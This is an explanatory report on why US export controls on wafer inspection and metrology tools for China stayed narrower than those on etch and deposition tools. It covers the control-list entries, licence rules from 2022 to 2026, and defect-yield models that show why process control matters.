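# Why US export controls on wafer inspection and metrology tools stayed narrower than those on etch and deposition

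## What inspection and metrology tools do and how US export rules reach them

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer by repeating a few steps hundreds of times. It lays down a thin film, prints a pattern on it, cuts the pattern into the film and cleans the wafer. Between steps, engineers check the work. Inspection means looking for defects, such as particles, broken lines, or bridges between lines that should not touch. Metrology means measuring what a step has made, such as line width, film thickness, or the position of one layer over another. The industry calls the two together process control.

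Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China to hold back Chinese production of advanced chips. It restricted process-control tools later, and less broadly, than the etch and deposition tools that remove and add material. Why officials wrote the rules that way is a separate question from whether the rules were wise, but both depend on what the tools do in a factory and which legal instruments apply to them.

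### One wafer through four steps

To add a layer of copper wiring to a wafer, a factory first needs an insulating film with narrow trenches, which later steps fill with metal.

Before product wafers enter the deposition chamber, where the film is made, engineers often run a blank wafer through it and count the particles the chamber added. If the count is high, they clean the chamber. After deposition, an optical tool measures the film's thickness at a few dozen points on the product wafer and produces a map. If the film is too thick near the edge, engineers may change the gas flow or the heating for later wafers.

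Patterning comes next. A machine called a track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the film. A scanner projects light through a mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the track then develops the resist so that it remains only where the film should stay. Engineers now measure the width of the openings in the resist. They also measure overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern sits on the layer beneath. If either measurement is out of limits, the factory can strip the resist and print again, but only before etching cuts the pattern into the film. Even when a wafer passes, the factory uses the overlay measurements to make small corrections to the scanner for the next batch.

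The etch tool then cuts the trenches with a plasma. Engineers measure the width again, along with the trenches' depth and wall angle, because an etch chamber's results drift as residue collects inside it. They correct the drift by adjusting the etch time, power or gas mixture.

After a clean to remove residue, the wafer goes to an inspection tool, which lists the coordinates where the surface differs from what it should be. There are sometimes thousands of them. Engineers look at a sample under an electron microscope and sort them into particles, missing trenches, bridges and harmless marks. The pattern of defects on the wafer often helps identify the cause. An arc of scratches suggests a handling or polishing fault, and a defect at the same spot in every exposure suggests a problem with the mask. Engineers trace the fault to a machine, fix it, and check whether the defect count falls on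 later wafers. Repeated over months, this work is called yield learning because it raises yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The argument for wider controls rests largely on yield learning.

Factories check only some wafers at some steps, because checking takes time and adds nothing to the wafer. They sample heavily when a process is new and more lightly once it is stable.

### The main types of tool

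Optical patterned-wafer inspection is the usual way to search for defects on a wafer that already carries circuits. The tool illuminates the wafer, often with ultraviolet light, and compares each chip with its neighbours. The chips should be identical, so a difference may be a defect. The method is fast, and it can detect defects much smaller than the wavelength of the light because it needs only a change in the scattered light, not a sharp image.

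Electron-beam inspection makes a similar comparison with a scanned beam of electrons. It resolves finer detail and can find broken connections below the surface, because a line cut off from the rest of the circuit charges differently under the beam and appears brighter or darker than it should. It is slow, so factories mostly use it on selected areas or while developing a process. Some toolmakers add more beams to speed it up.

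Unpatterned-wafer inspection works on bare or film-covered wafers with no circuits on them. A laser scans the spinning wafer, and any particle or scratch scatters light that shows up against a dark background. Wafer makers use these tools to certify their wafers, and chip factories use them to check chambers with blank wafers.

Mask inspection tools look for defects on the mask, where a single flaw can print with every exposure. They compare repeated areas of the mask with each other, or the whole mask with the design file. Mask makers inspect masks before delivery, and factories inspect them again during use because particles and haze build up.

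Critical-dimension electron microscopes measure "critical dimensions", the widths that the manufacturing process must keep within tolerance. As the beam crosses a line on the wafer, more electrons come off at the two edges than in the middle, so the signal peaks at each edge. The distance between the peaks gives the line's width to a fraction of a nanometre.

Overlay metrology tools measure small targets that the scanner prints in both layers, usually beside the chips. Some image the two targets and compute the offset between them. Others shine light on a pair of stacked gratings and calculate the offset from an imbalance in the diffracted light. Related tools measure the wafer's shape before exposure, since a warped wafer shifts the pattern.

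Optical tools measure film thickness and feature shape indirectly. The tool reflects light off the wafer at many wavelengths, compares the resulting spectrum with spectra computed for different film thicknesses or trench profiles, and takes the closest match as the measurement. Software is therefore a large part of the instrument. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out control list text in which one entry covers such tools for 300-millimetre wafers only if they contain software designed for measuring non-planar transistors, the raised type in modern logic chips.

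Etch and deposition tools change the wafer, while inspection and metrology tools are meant only to examine it, so denying them to a factory has different effects. A factory cannot build a structure without an etch tool able to cut it. It may still build the structure without a good inspection tool, but its engineers may not discover a fault until electrical test weeks later, with little to show which of several hundred steps caused it. The factory mainly loses time and yield. The distinction is not absolute, because at the smallest dimensions a scanner without overlay measurements would soon print unusable layers.

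Officials also describe the two groups of tools differently. The control list identifies many deposition tools by a recipe, such as depositing cobalt or ruthenium from a given type of chemical within a given temperature range. It identifies patterned-wafer inspection tools largely by sensitivity, with a threshold defect size of 21 nanometres. A recipe can be specific to one family of chip designs, but sensitivity varies continuously, so officials have to choose a cutoff.

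### KLA

KLA, based in Milpitas, California, is the largest supplier of process-control equipment. Its process-control segment covers wafer inspection, mask (reticle) inspection and metrology, and includes service as well as new machines, as KLA explains in its annual report for fiscal 2025. In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, the segment brought in $3.754 billion of KLA's $4.136 billion in revenue, or about 91 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026). KLA also sells some etch and deposition equipment for specialised uses, but the segment that includes it brought in only $139.5 million. Export rules on process-control tools therefore affect KLA's main business.

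### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. For chipmaking tools, it usually requires the seller to apply for a licence rather than banning the sale outright. BIS decides each application on its facts, except for transactions where its written policy presumes denial. Several rules can trigger the licence requirement, and more than one can apply to the same sale.

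A seller with an order for an overlay tool from a Chinese factory first checks the Commerce Control List, whose numbered entries describe products by their technical features. Under the January 2025 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a paragraph of entry 3B993 covers an overlay tool only if it measures overlay on product wafers, after the resist develops or after the etch, with an accuracy of 0.5 nanometres or better. The tool must also either be designed for integration with a track or be able to change wavelength and take a measurement in under 25 milliseconds. The entry also covers specially designed components and accessories, and parallel entries cover the related software and technology.

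Each entry has its own licence requirements, so the entry number matters as much as the description. The strictest controls on etch and deposition tools are in entry 3B001. Wafer inspection and metrology tools of the kinds just described are in 3B993 and 3B994. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) told clients that 3B993 covers certain equipment released from the stricter controls of 3B001, and that 3B994 covers equipment that can support advanced production but does not warrant controls as strict.

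A countrywide control depends on the destination alone. The etch and deposition tools in 3B001 need a licence for Macau and for every country in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. The identity of the buyer makes no difference to the requirement. A plant that makes chips for washing machines needs the same licence as one that makes processors for AI. (Two kinds of etch tool in the entry carry a worldwide control as well.)

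An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product. Here the seller needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its equipment will go to a facility in China that produces advanced-node chips. The control can therefore reach a tool that no countrywide control covers, but it relies on the seller finding out what happens inside the factory. To help sellers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes warning signs, called red flags. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a physical connection that allows production to run across two buildings, one of which makes advanced-node chips. BIS counts each building as a separate facility, but in this case the seller has to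 treat both as covered unless it can show otherwise.

The same section of the regulations also restricts supplies to Chinese toolmakers. A supplier needs a licence to send any item on the control list to China for the development or production of equipment covered by certain entries, including 3B993 and 3B994. This rule would cover a listed American component for a Chinese overlay tool of the controlled type. A separate provision restricts "US persons", such as American engineers, from supporting advanced-node production in China, which can include servicing machines already in place.

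The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Because BIS has already assessed these buyers, sellers have less to investigate themselves. In December 2024 BIS marked some organisations on the list with a "Footnote 5" for their involvement in advanced chipmaking, which extends US control over foreign-made equipment going to them. Foreign competition affects how BIS reviews licence applications for these organisations. Unless an organisation's own listing provides otherwise, BIS reviews an application case by case when a foreign-made item that performs the same function needs no licence under these rules.

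US law applies to an overlay tool built in a Japanese, Dutch or Singaporean plant only through special rules of jurisdiction, including the foreign direct product rules. These cover a foreign-made tool if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, if the plant that made it or a major part of that plant is such a product, or if it contains something, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind. The last test is very wide. Modern inspection and metrology tools contain many chips, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, American tools are so common in chip factories that sellers can presume any chip to be the product of at least one. The bureau therefore treats even one chip inside a listed machine as a red flag.

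The other route is the *de minimis* rule, under which a foreign-made machine ordinarily falls outside US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent for China. In December 2024 BIS removed that allowance for chipmaking tools that contain a US-origin chip if they are on the strict part of the list and going to China, or elsewhere on the list and going to Footnote 5 entities.

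These jurisdiction rules treat the two groups of tools differently. A foreign-made etch or deposition tool listed in 3B001 can come under US control whoever the Chinese buyer is. A foreign-made inspection tool in 3B993 or 3B994 comes under US control through the Footnote 5 rule, which depends on the buyer. The January 2025 amendments widened that rule from the marked organisations to any facility that produces advanced-node logic or DRAM chips, though not NAND. Both rules make broad exceptions for exports from a list of partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS reasons that these countries' governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the authority to control the key tools themselves. Japanese and Dutch firms make process-control equipment, so the effect of US policy depends partly on what their governments decide.

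### What counts as an advanced-node chip

The end-use control and the Footnote 5 rule both need a definition of an advanced chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a separate definition for each of three kinds of chip.

Under the regulation, a logic chip, which computes, is advanced if it uses a non-planar transistor or is made with a production process of 16/14 nanometres or less. That figure is the name of a process generation, not the size of any one part, and the regulation defines it using a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap. A NAND chip, which stores data without power, is advanced if it has at least 128 layers of memory.

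DRAM, the working memory of a computer, has three alternative tests, and meeting any one is enough:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres;
- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre;
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link stacked chips, in a single die.

The density test divides a die's capacity by its area. A 16-gigabit die with an area of 75 square millimetres has a density of about 0.21 gigabits per square millimetre and counts as advanced. A die with the same capacity and an area of 85 square millimetres has a density of about 0.19, which is below the limit.

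BIS had trouble setting these thresholds. Its 2022 standard for DRAM was an "18 nanometre half-pitch", a measure of the spacing between repeated lines. In December 2024 it replaced this with a cell area of 0.0019 square micrometres and a density of 0.288, both taken from an industry roadmap. Weeks later it concluded that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and that real DRAM of the same generation was less dense, so the definition missed some factories it had meant to cover. The January 2025 figures brought them back in. The 75-square-millimetre die in the example would have fallen below the December density limit. A small change in a threshold can therefore determine whether the controls apply to a whole factory and every tool it orders.

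A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds controls on the design and fabrication of advanced-node chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US government links advanced-node chips to military AI because training and running large AI models takes a large amount of computing power, which these chips supply more efficiently than older ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that the resulting AI systems could make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and could also be used for electronic warfare and signals intelligence.

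## Which tools were restricted, when, and for which buyers

American companies have needed a licence to sell inspection and metrology tools to China's advanced-node factories since October 2022. With few exceptions, they can still sell these tools without a licence to Chinese factories that make only mature-node chips. They need a licence to sell the etch and deposition tools in entry 3B001 to either kind of factory. The controls on inspection and metrology tools are narrower mainly in this sense. BIS created this difference through a series of rules between 2022 and 2024, and in the last of them it also loosened the controls on some etch and deposition tools to match those on inspection tools.

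### Before October 2022

The control list already divided chipmaking equipment into two groups. One group, in entries 3B001 and 3B002, came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states agree on common lists of goods to control. Sellers needed a licence to ship them to China. Entry 3B001 covered machines that grow thin crystalline films, a form of deposition, though much of the wording concerned materials other than silicon. It also covered certain ion implanters, lithography machines and masks, but no etch tools. Entry 3B002 covered test equipment for microwave components, but no inspection or metrology tools.

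3B001 had once covered etch tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the United States lifted that control in 2015 because comparable tools were available from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It had also lifted an earlier control on deposition equipment as the technology advanced and foreign suppliers appeared.

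The other group, in entries 3B991 and 3B992, was much broader. Entry 3B991 covered general manufacturing equipment, including common types of plasma etch tool, chemical vapour deposition tools and mask inspection tools. Entry 3B992 covered inspection and test equipment. One of its paragraphs describes automatic optical tools that find defects of 0.6 micrometres or less by comparing patterns, a description that fits practically any modern patterned-wafer inspection tool. Another covers equipment that measures line width. But BIS listed both entries only for anti-terrorism reasons, and such a listing requires a licence for only a handful of countries, not including China.

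Just before the new controls, an American company could sell both etch and process-control tools to almost any Chinese chip factory without government permission, unless the buyer was on the Entity List or had a military connection.

### October 2022: a list of deposition tools and a rule about factories

BIS released its first package on 7 October 2022, creating a new entry, 3B090, for equipment it considered essential to advanced-node chips. All eleven numbered paragraphs described deposition tools, such as machines that plate a wafer with cobalt or fill very narrow contacts with tungsten, and none covered etch, inspection or metrology tools. The entry controlled exports to all of China, and BIS extended it to Macau in January 2023.

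The same package introduced the end-use control, which applied to any product under US jurisdiction, whether or not it was on the control list, and so did cover process control tools. From that month on, optical inspection tools in 3B992 and etch tools in 3B991 both needed a licence if they were for an advanced-node factory. BIS also required a licence when a seller knew its equipment would make chips in China but did not know whether the factory made advanced-node chips.

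For the next year, the new rules therefore restricted deposition tools more tightly than all other tools. They restricted etch and inspection tools equally.

A third provision restricted supplies to Chinese toolmakers. In October 2022 it covered any product under US jurisdiction. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed with companies that this was too broad and limited it to products on the control list. The provision remained broad because it applied to supplies for making equipment in 3B991 and 3B992 as well as in the stricter entries. An American company could therefore sell a finished 3B992 inspection tool to a Chinese mature-node factory without a licence, but it needed one to send a listed component to a Chinese company building a similar tool. One company asked BIS to remove 3B991 and 3B992 from the provision. BIS declined, arguing that a domestic Chinese equipment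 industry would erode its other controls.

### October 2023: etch tools and EUV mask inspection

BIS published its second package of equipment controls in October 2023, and most of it took effect on 17 November. The package eliminated entry 3B090 and moved its contents into 3B001, alongside similar products. It also extended the countrywide control from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo.

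Some deposition controls became narrower in the move. A company had pointed out that one paragraph of 3B090, on physical vapour deposition of cobalt, also described equipment that factories had used for more than a decade at the 65-nanometre generation. BIS agreed and removed the paragraph. Another paragraph, on chemical vapour deposition of tungsten, was worded loosely enough to cover tools that had been in use for more than two decades at 90 nanometres and above, so BIS made it more specific. With these changes, BIS was already trying to keep deposition tools for older chips out of the strict entry before it had listed any wafer inspection tools.

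BIS then added etch tools to 3B001:

- tools for isotropic dry etching, which cuts in all directions rather than straight down, if they remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon;
- wet-chemical tools with the same selectivity;
- two types of tool for anisotropic dry etching, which cuts vertically.

The first type is used to make gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. Making them requires etching away layers of silicon-germanium sideways while leaving the silicon between them intact, so the tool is clearly tied to a particular generation of chip. BIS also added deposition, lithography, annealing and cleaning tools, and judged that nearly all the new items were used only for advanced-node logic chips.

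This package imposed a countrywide control on one type of inspection tool. BIS added inspection equipment to the title of 3B002 and created a new paragraph, 3B002.c, for tools that inspect masks and mask blanks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced method of printing patterns. The paragraph does not cover tools that inspect masks for older lithography, or any wafer inspection tools.

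The neighbouring paragraph, 3B002.b, is the old paragraph on testing microwave chips under a new letter, though it is easy to misread as a second control on process-control tools. BIS included it in the countrywide control for China in 2023 and removed it in December 2024, returning it to the ordinary Wassenaar licence requirement.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control specialised inspection tools for EUV under 3B002.c, it explained that inspection tools raise a factory's throughput by improving its processes, quality and yields. It therefore understood the value of these tools to a factory at least a year before it listed any for wafers.

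### September 2024: electron microscopes that image chips

In September 2024, a BIS rule aligned several US controls with those of allied governments. It created entry 3B903 for scanning electron microscopes designed to image semiconductor devices or integrated circuits. The licence requirement is worldwide, with an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. On paper, this is stricter than the 3B001 controls that apply only to embargoed countries.

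The entry covers a microscope only if it combines very accurate positioning with the ability to join many images into one large picture. Those features fit an instrument for mapping a whole chip, for example to analyse its design, better than they fit the microscopes that measure line widths on a production line. The same rule introduced the worldwide control on two of the etch tools in 3B001, including the type used for gate-all-around transistors.

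### December 2024: the first entries for mainstream process control

BIS added tools for patterned-wafer inspection, overlay metrology and optical measurement of films and shapes to the newer control entries only in December 2024. The rule took effect on 2 December, and companies had to comply with the changes to the equipment entries by 31 December. BIS created two new entries for these tools, 3B993 and 3B994, instead of putting them in 3B001 or 3B002. The new entries were for equipment that can help make advanced-node chips but that BIS believed also had legitimate uses in older production.

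Entry 3B993 covers the more sensitive patterned-wafer inspection tools, both optical and electron-beam. It also covers stand-alone tools that measure a wafer's shape before exposure to improve the most advanced lithography, and certain tools that measure overlay or focus afterwards. Entry 3B994 covers optical tools that measure films and shapes and have software for non-planar transistors. Each process-control paragraph covers only the tools that fit its technical wording, and the rest remain in the older entries. Neither new entry has a paragraph for critical-dimension electron microscopes, unpatterned-wafer inspection or the inspection of ordinary masks.

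The table shows what each entry requires by itself for a shipment from the United States to China. The end-use control and the Entity List also apply.

| Entry | Main contents relevant here | Buyers in China for which the listing requires a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | Etch, deposition, lithography and cleaning tools specific to advanced-node chips, plus older Wassenaar items | All |
| 3B002 | EUV mask inspection; test equipment for microwave components | All |
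| 3B903 | Scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips | All, as part of a worldwide control |
| 3B993 | Patterned-wafer inspection; wafer-shape, overlay and focus metrology; some etch, deposition, lithography, annealing and cleaning tools | Footnote 5 entities |
| 3B994 | Optical film and shape metrology; some ion implanters | Footnote 5 entities |
| 3B991 | Other manufacturing equipment, including ordinary mask inspection | None |
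| 3B992 | Other inspection, measurement and test equipment | None |

A count of paragraphs in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) December 2024 text gives a rough measure of the difference. Entry 3B001 has five kinds of etch tool and eighteen paragraphs on deposition tools, all under the countrywide control for China. The lower-level entry 3B993 has another three on etch and four on deposition. Process control has three paragraphs in the lower-level entries. It has one under the countrywide control, which covers EUV masks, and a second if the microscopes in 3B903 count as process control. BIS used both levels for etch and deposition but only the lower one for wafer inspection and metrology. Paragraphs vary greatly in breadth, so these counts do not measure the share of each market that the rules cover.

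### Seven tools that moved down

The same rule relaxed some controls on other equipment. BIS took seven items that had been in 3B001 since the October 2023 package and moved them to 3B993:

- a type of etch tool for deep, narrow features;
- two types of deposition tool for films containing silicon and carbon;
- a less advanced class of deep-ultraviolet lithography scanner;
- annealing equipment that reflows metal to close gaps in it;
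- two types of cleaning tool.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called these tools "node-agnostic" because factories used them to make both old and new generations of chips. Just over a year earlier, it had judged that almost everything it was adding to 3B001 was used only to make advanced logic chips. It had either learned more about how factories used the tools or begun to apply its own test more strictly.

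In mid-2024 an American company needed a licence to sell the deep-feature etch tool to a Chinese factory that made only mature-node chips. After the move took effect, the company no longer needed one, as long as the factory was not on the Entity List and the company knew what the factory made. BIS kept a tighter control on one of the deposition tools by leaving a more demanding version of the paragraph in 3B001.

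Since December 2024, the controls have also treated some etch and deposition tools differently from others, which complicates the contrast with process control. A Chinese mature-node factory can buy a 3B993 etch tool on the same terms as a 3B993 inspection tool. The remaining difference is that BIS found many etch and deposition tools, but no wafer inspection or metrology tools, specific enough to advanced chips for a countrywide control.

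### Three tools and four buyers

Suppose an American company ships three tools from the United States to Chinese-owned factories in China: an etch tool under the countrywide part of 3B001, an inspection tool under 3B993, and an older inspection tool under 3B992. No licence exception applies. "Unlisted" means the factory is not on the Entity List.

| Tool | Unlisted advanced-node factory | Footnote 5 entity | Unlisted mature-node factory | Unlisted factory, node unknown to the seller |
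|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001 etch tool | Licence: countrywide control (§§ 742.4(a)(4) and 742.6(a)(6)) and end-use control (§ 744.23(a)(2)(i)) | Licence: countrywide control and Entity List (§ 744.11) | Licence: countrywide control | Licence: countrywide control and end-use control (§ 744.23(a)(2)(ii)) |
| 3B993 inspection tool | Licence: end-use control (§ 744.23(a)(2)(i)) | Licence: Footnote 5 control (§ 742.6(a)(11)) and Entity List (§ 744.11) | No licence | Licence: end-use control (§ 744.23(a)(2)(ii)) |
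| 3B992 inspection tool | Licence: end-use control (§ 744.23(a)(2)(i)) | Licence: Entity List (§ 744.11) | No licence | Licence: end-use control (§ 744.23(a)(2)(ii)) |

Ten of the twelve sales need a licence. The type of tool affects whether a licence is needed only when the buyer is an unlisted mature-node factory, so the two kinds of control differ in practice only for that buyer.

Even there, BIS reviews the application for the etch tool case by case if no end-use or end-user rule applies to the factory. The seller still bears the cost and delay of applying, and the government learns of the sale before it happens. The seller of an inspection tool decides alone whether such a rule applies.

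The seller needs positive grounds for that judgement. If it merely lacks evidence of advanced production, it falls in the last column, not the third. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a distributor that supplies several Chinese factories and cannot say where every unit ends up. Such a distributor needs a licence for every shipment except those it can show will not be used to make chips in China. A written assurance from the buyer is good practice, but it is not enough if other information suggests otherwise. A seller that deliberately avoids finding out breaks the rules. BIS conceded that some companies would find this hard to comply with, and it expected Chinese factories that were open about their production to be less affected.

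This rule for uncertain cases applies only to products in particular groups of the control list, including the 3B entries. If a tool is so ordinary that no entry describes it, the seller needs a licence when it knows that the factory makes advanced-node chips, but not when it is unsure.

### What listing in 3B993 added

The two inspection tools in the table have the same results in every column. So for direct sales from the United States, the December 2024 entries did not by themselves impose a licence requirement on a new group of Chinese buyers. The end-use control already covered advanced-node factories, and a company on the Entity List generally needs a licence to receive any American product. Naming buyers probably did more than the new tool entries to change who needed a licence. Companies had asked BIS for years to name the factories it was worried about, so that competing sellers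 would not reach different conclusions about the same customer.

Listing a tool in 3B993 or 3B994 also closed off most licence exceptions for shipments to China. One of these is Restricted Fabrication Facility, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in December 2024 for factories that are on the Entity List but do not currently make advanced-node chips. Only one organisation was eligible at the outset. A seller can use the exception to supply that organisation with an inspection tool in the older 3B992 entry without a licence, but cannot use it for tools in 3B993 or 3B994, or for items to maintain such tools already in the factory. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before the shipment, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced-node chips. BIS expected about 306 advance notices a year.

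The distinction between 3B993 and the other entries also matters for tools made abroad. Suppose that a Footnote 5 entity orders from plants in Singapore, and that US jurisdiction over the tools rests only on the Footnote 5 rule. Under the December 2024 text:

- a plant with an American parent needs a US licence for tools in 3B992, 3B993 and 3B994;
- a plant with a Japanese parent needs one for tools in 3B993, but not for those in 3B992 or 3B994;
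- a Japanese company that ships from Japan needs no US licence for any of them, although Japanese law may require a Japanese one.

US export rules treat an overlay tool and a film-thickness tool the same when they are sold from the United States, but can treat them differently when they ship from a Japanese-owned plant in Singapore. American companies that ship from Singapore also face a broader requirement than their Japanese competitors there.

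The restriction on US persons also differs by tool. It covers work on foreign equipment, even when the equipment is outside US jurisdiction. For tools under the countrywide control in 3B001 and for EUV mask inspection tools, it applies regardless of what the factory makes. BIS did not extend this broader restriction to tools in 3B993 or 3B994, so an American engineer who services a foreign-made wafer inspection tool is restricted only if the factory makes advanced-node chips.

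### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The corrected DRAM definition of January 2025 moved some memory factories from the table's mature-node column to its advanced-node column, so their suppliers then needed licences for every kind of inspection tool. The wider rule issued that month on foreign-made tools does not change the results for a tool shipped from the United States.

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would apply Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, broadly those at least half owned by listed companies. The rule could matter a good deal for process control. A subsidiary that is not itself listed counts as an unlisted factory in the table, so it can buy inspection tools without a licence if it makes only mature-node chips. Under the affiliates rule it would need one. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's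 *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, the seller can still treat such a subsidiary separately from its listed parent, subject to the usual checks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main changes concern data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, exports of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and the checks that chip manufacturers make on their customers. Its summary lists no change to the licence levels for etch, deposition or process-control tools.

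An exemption from the rule on supplies for toolmaking in China, in the form of a temporary general licence, is due to expire on 31 December 2026. For example, an American toolmaker can use it to send a listed component, without an individual licence, to a workshop in China that builds the component into a part for the toolmaker's inspection machines. BIS introduced the exemption in 2023 to give companies from the United States and allied countries time to find other suppliers or apply for licences. In December 2024 it extended the deadline by a year and added items from the new process-control entries. Neither of the November 2026 rules extends the deadline again. If the exemption lapses, some makers of inspection tools will need individual licences to keep supplying their Chinese workshops, or will have to move the work elsewhere. Chinese factories will still be able to buy the same inspection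 tools, because the exemption does not apply to sales of finished tools.

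## The case for wider controls: faster yield improvement

American companies already need a licence to sell inspection and metrology tools to advanced-node factories in China, so a countrywide control would mainly affect sales to unlisted mature-node factories. Supporters of a wider control therefore have to show both that the tools make a large difference to China's output of advanced chips and that too many tools reach advanced production under the present rules. The technical argument, which is mainly about yield, addresses only the first point.

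Fuller (2023), who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, wrote that inspection and metrology machines are critical to high yields and that a factory without good ones is much less efficient. He counted almost all process-control equipment as critical. He also blamed loose licensing for helping SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produce a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in 2023. He said SMIC ordered equipment in the name of its older factories when only its advanced factory in Shanghai could plausibly use it. Fuller did not propose a list of metrology tools to control, so a countrywide control goes further than his criticism of licensing.

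Engineers cannot remove defects that they cannot find, so a factory with poor inspection tools improves its yields slowly. BIS accepted much of this argument in 2023, when it gave better yields as a reason to control EUV mask inspection. The gain to a government from withholding the tools depends on how strongly yield responds to defects, how much inspection speeds up their removal, and what the factory could do instead.

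### How engineers find and remove a defect

When yield on a new process is low and engineers suspect the wiring layers, they first decide which steps to check. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated that metrology plays a key role in up to half of all manufacturing steps. Engineers also choose how sensitive the inspection tool should be. At its most sensitive setting, it scans slowly and reports thousands of harmless marks, so they look for a setting that catches most of the damaging defects but keeps the list short enough to work through.

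After sorting the marks into classes, engineers compare the inspection map with electrical test results for the same wafers to learn which classes reduce yield. If chips with a small bridge between two lines fail far more often than chips without one, bridges are reducing yield. Engineers can ignore faint stains if stained chips fail no more often than clean ones.

Engineers trace the bridges by inspecting the same wafer before and after each suspect step. A defect that appears only in the second inspection came from the step in between. If several chambers perform that step, the engineers split a batch of wafers among the chambers and compare the defect counts. After fixing the faulty chamber, they turn to the next most damaging class of defect.

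Early detection also saves wafers. In an invented example, an etch chamber processes 60 wafers a day in batches of 25, and the factory inspects one batch in ten. If a fault begins just after an inspected batch, up to 250 wafers pass through before the next inspection is complete. If engineers need another day to review the result, the fault reaches about 310 wafers. If nobody notices until electrical test eight weeks later, it reaches 3,360. Inspecting one batch in five would cut the 250 to 125 but require about twice as much inspection capacity at that step, so the number of tools a factory can buy matters as well as their quality.

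### From defect density to yield

The simplest yield model assumes that chip-killing defects land on the wafer at random and independently of one another. The number of defects on a chip then follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the chip's area *A* multiplied by the defect density *D*. A chip works only if it has no such defect, and the probability of that is

Y = exp(−A·D).

An AI chip of, say, 6 square centimetres is far more sensitive to defects than a chip of 1 square centimetre, which is closer to the size of a phone processor. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 whole copies of the larger chip.

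| Defects per cm² | Yield, 6 cm² chip | Working 6 cm² chips per wafer | Yield, 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 4 or 5 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 27 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 49 | 90% |

When defect density falls from 0.5 to 0.1, output of the large chip rises elevenfold, while output of the small chip rises by half. Improving yield therefore helps a maker of AI processors, which US policy is trying to limit, much more than a maker of small controllers.

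Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar calculation for Huawei, which designs China's most widely produced AI chips. It assumed that a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres yields 70 per cent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a chip of 800 square millimetres would yield only 12 per cent. Huawei seems to have designed around the problem. Its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thought yield was the likely reason for the change, because more of the new dies would come from SMIC. At the same defect density, the smaller die would yield about 35 per cent and the larger one about 18 per cent, so Huawei could roughly double its usable silicon per wafer without reducing defects.

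The Poisson model underestimates yield when defects cluster, as they often do. A scratch or a burst of particles can put ten defects on one chip and none on its neighbours, so only one chip fails. Engineers then prefer the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), in which a smaller α means stronger clustering and a very large α gives nearly the Poisson result. The two models differ most for large chips on a process with many defects and nearly agree for small chips on a clean process.

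With α = 2, the 6 square centimetre chip yields 16 per cent at a defect density of 0.5 and 59 per cent at 0.1. The same drop in defect density therefore raises output by a factor of 3.7, compared with 11 under the Poisson model. The gain is still large, but the Poisson figures overstate it at a factory whose defects cluster.

Neither model covers every loss, since a chip with no defects can still run too slowly or use too much power. But some defects that the formula counts as fatal ruin only part of a chip, because a company can often switch off the faulty section of a large processor and sell the rest as a lesser product.

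### How fast defect density falls

A common approximation is that engineers remove a constant fraction of the remaining defects in each period, which gives an exponential decline:

D(t) = D₀·exp(−t/τ).

The time constant τ is the time defect density takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 takes ln 5, or about 1.6, time constants, which is about 10 months if τ is 6 months and 19 months if it is 12. After 10 months, under the Poisson model, the faster factory gets a 55 per cent yield on the large chip and the slower one gets 26 per cent.

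The time constant depends on how quickly engineers can inspect wafers, classify the defects, trace their causes and fix them. If each round of this work removes a tenth of the remaining defects, the time constant is about nine and a half rounds. That is 6 months if a round takes a little under three weeks, and 12 months if it takes five and a half. Waiting for wafers to reach the end of the line is much slower than either, since an advanced wafer spends two or three months in the factory. Actual curves are less smooth than this because teams work on many problems at once and a change to the process can push defect density back up.

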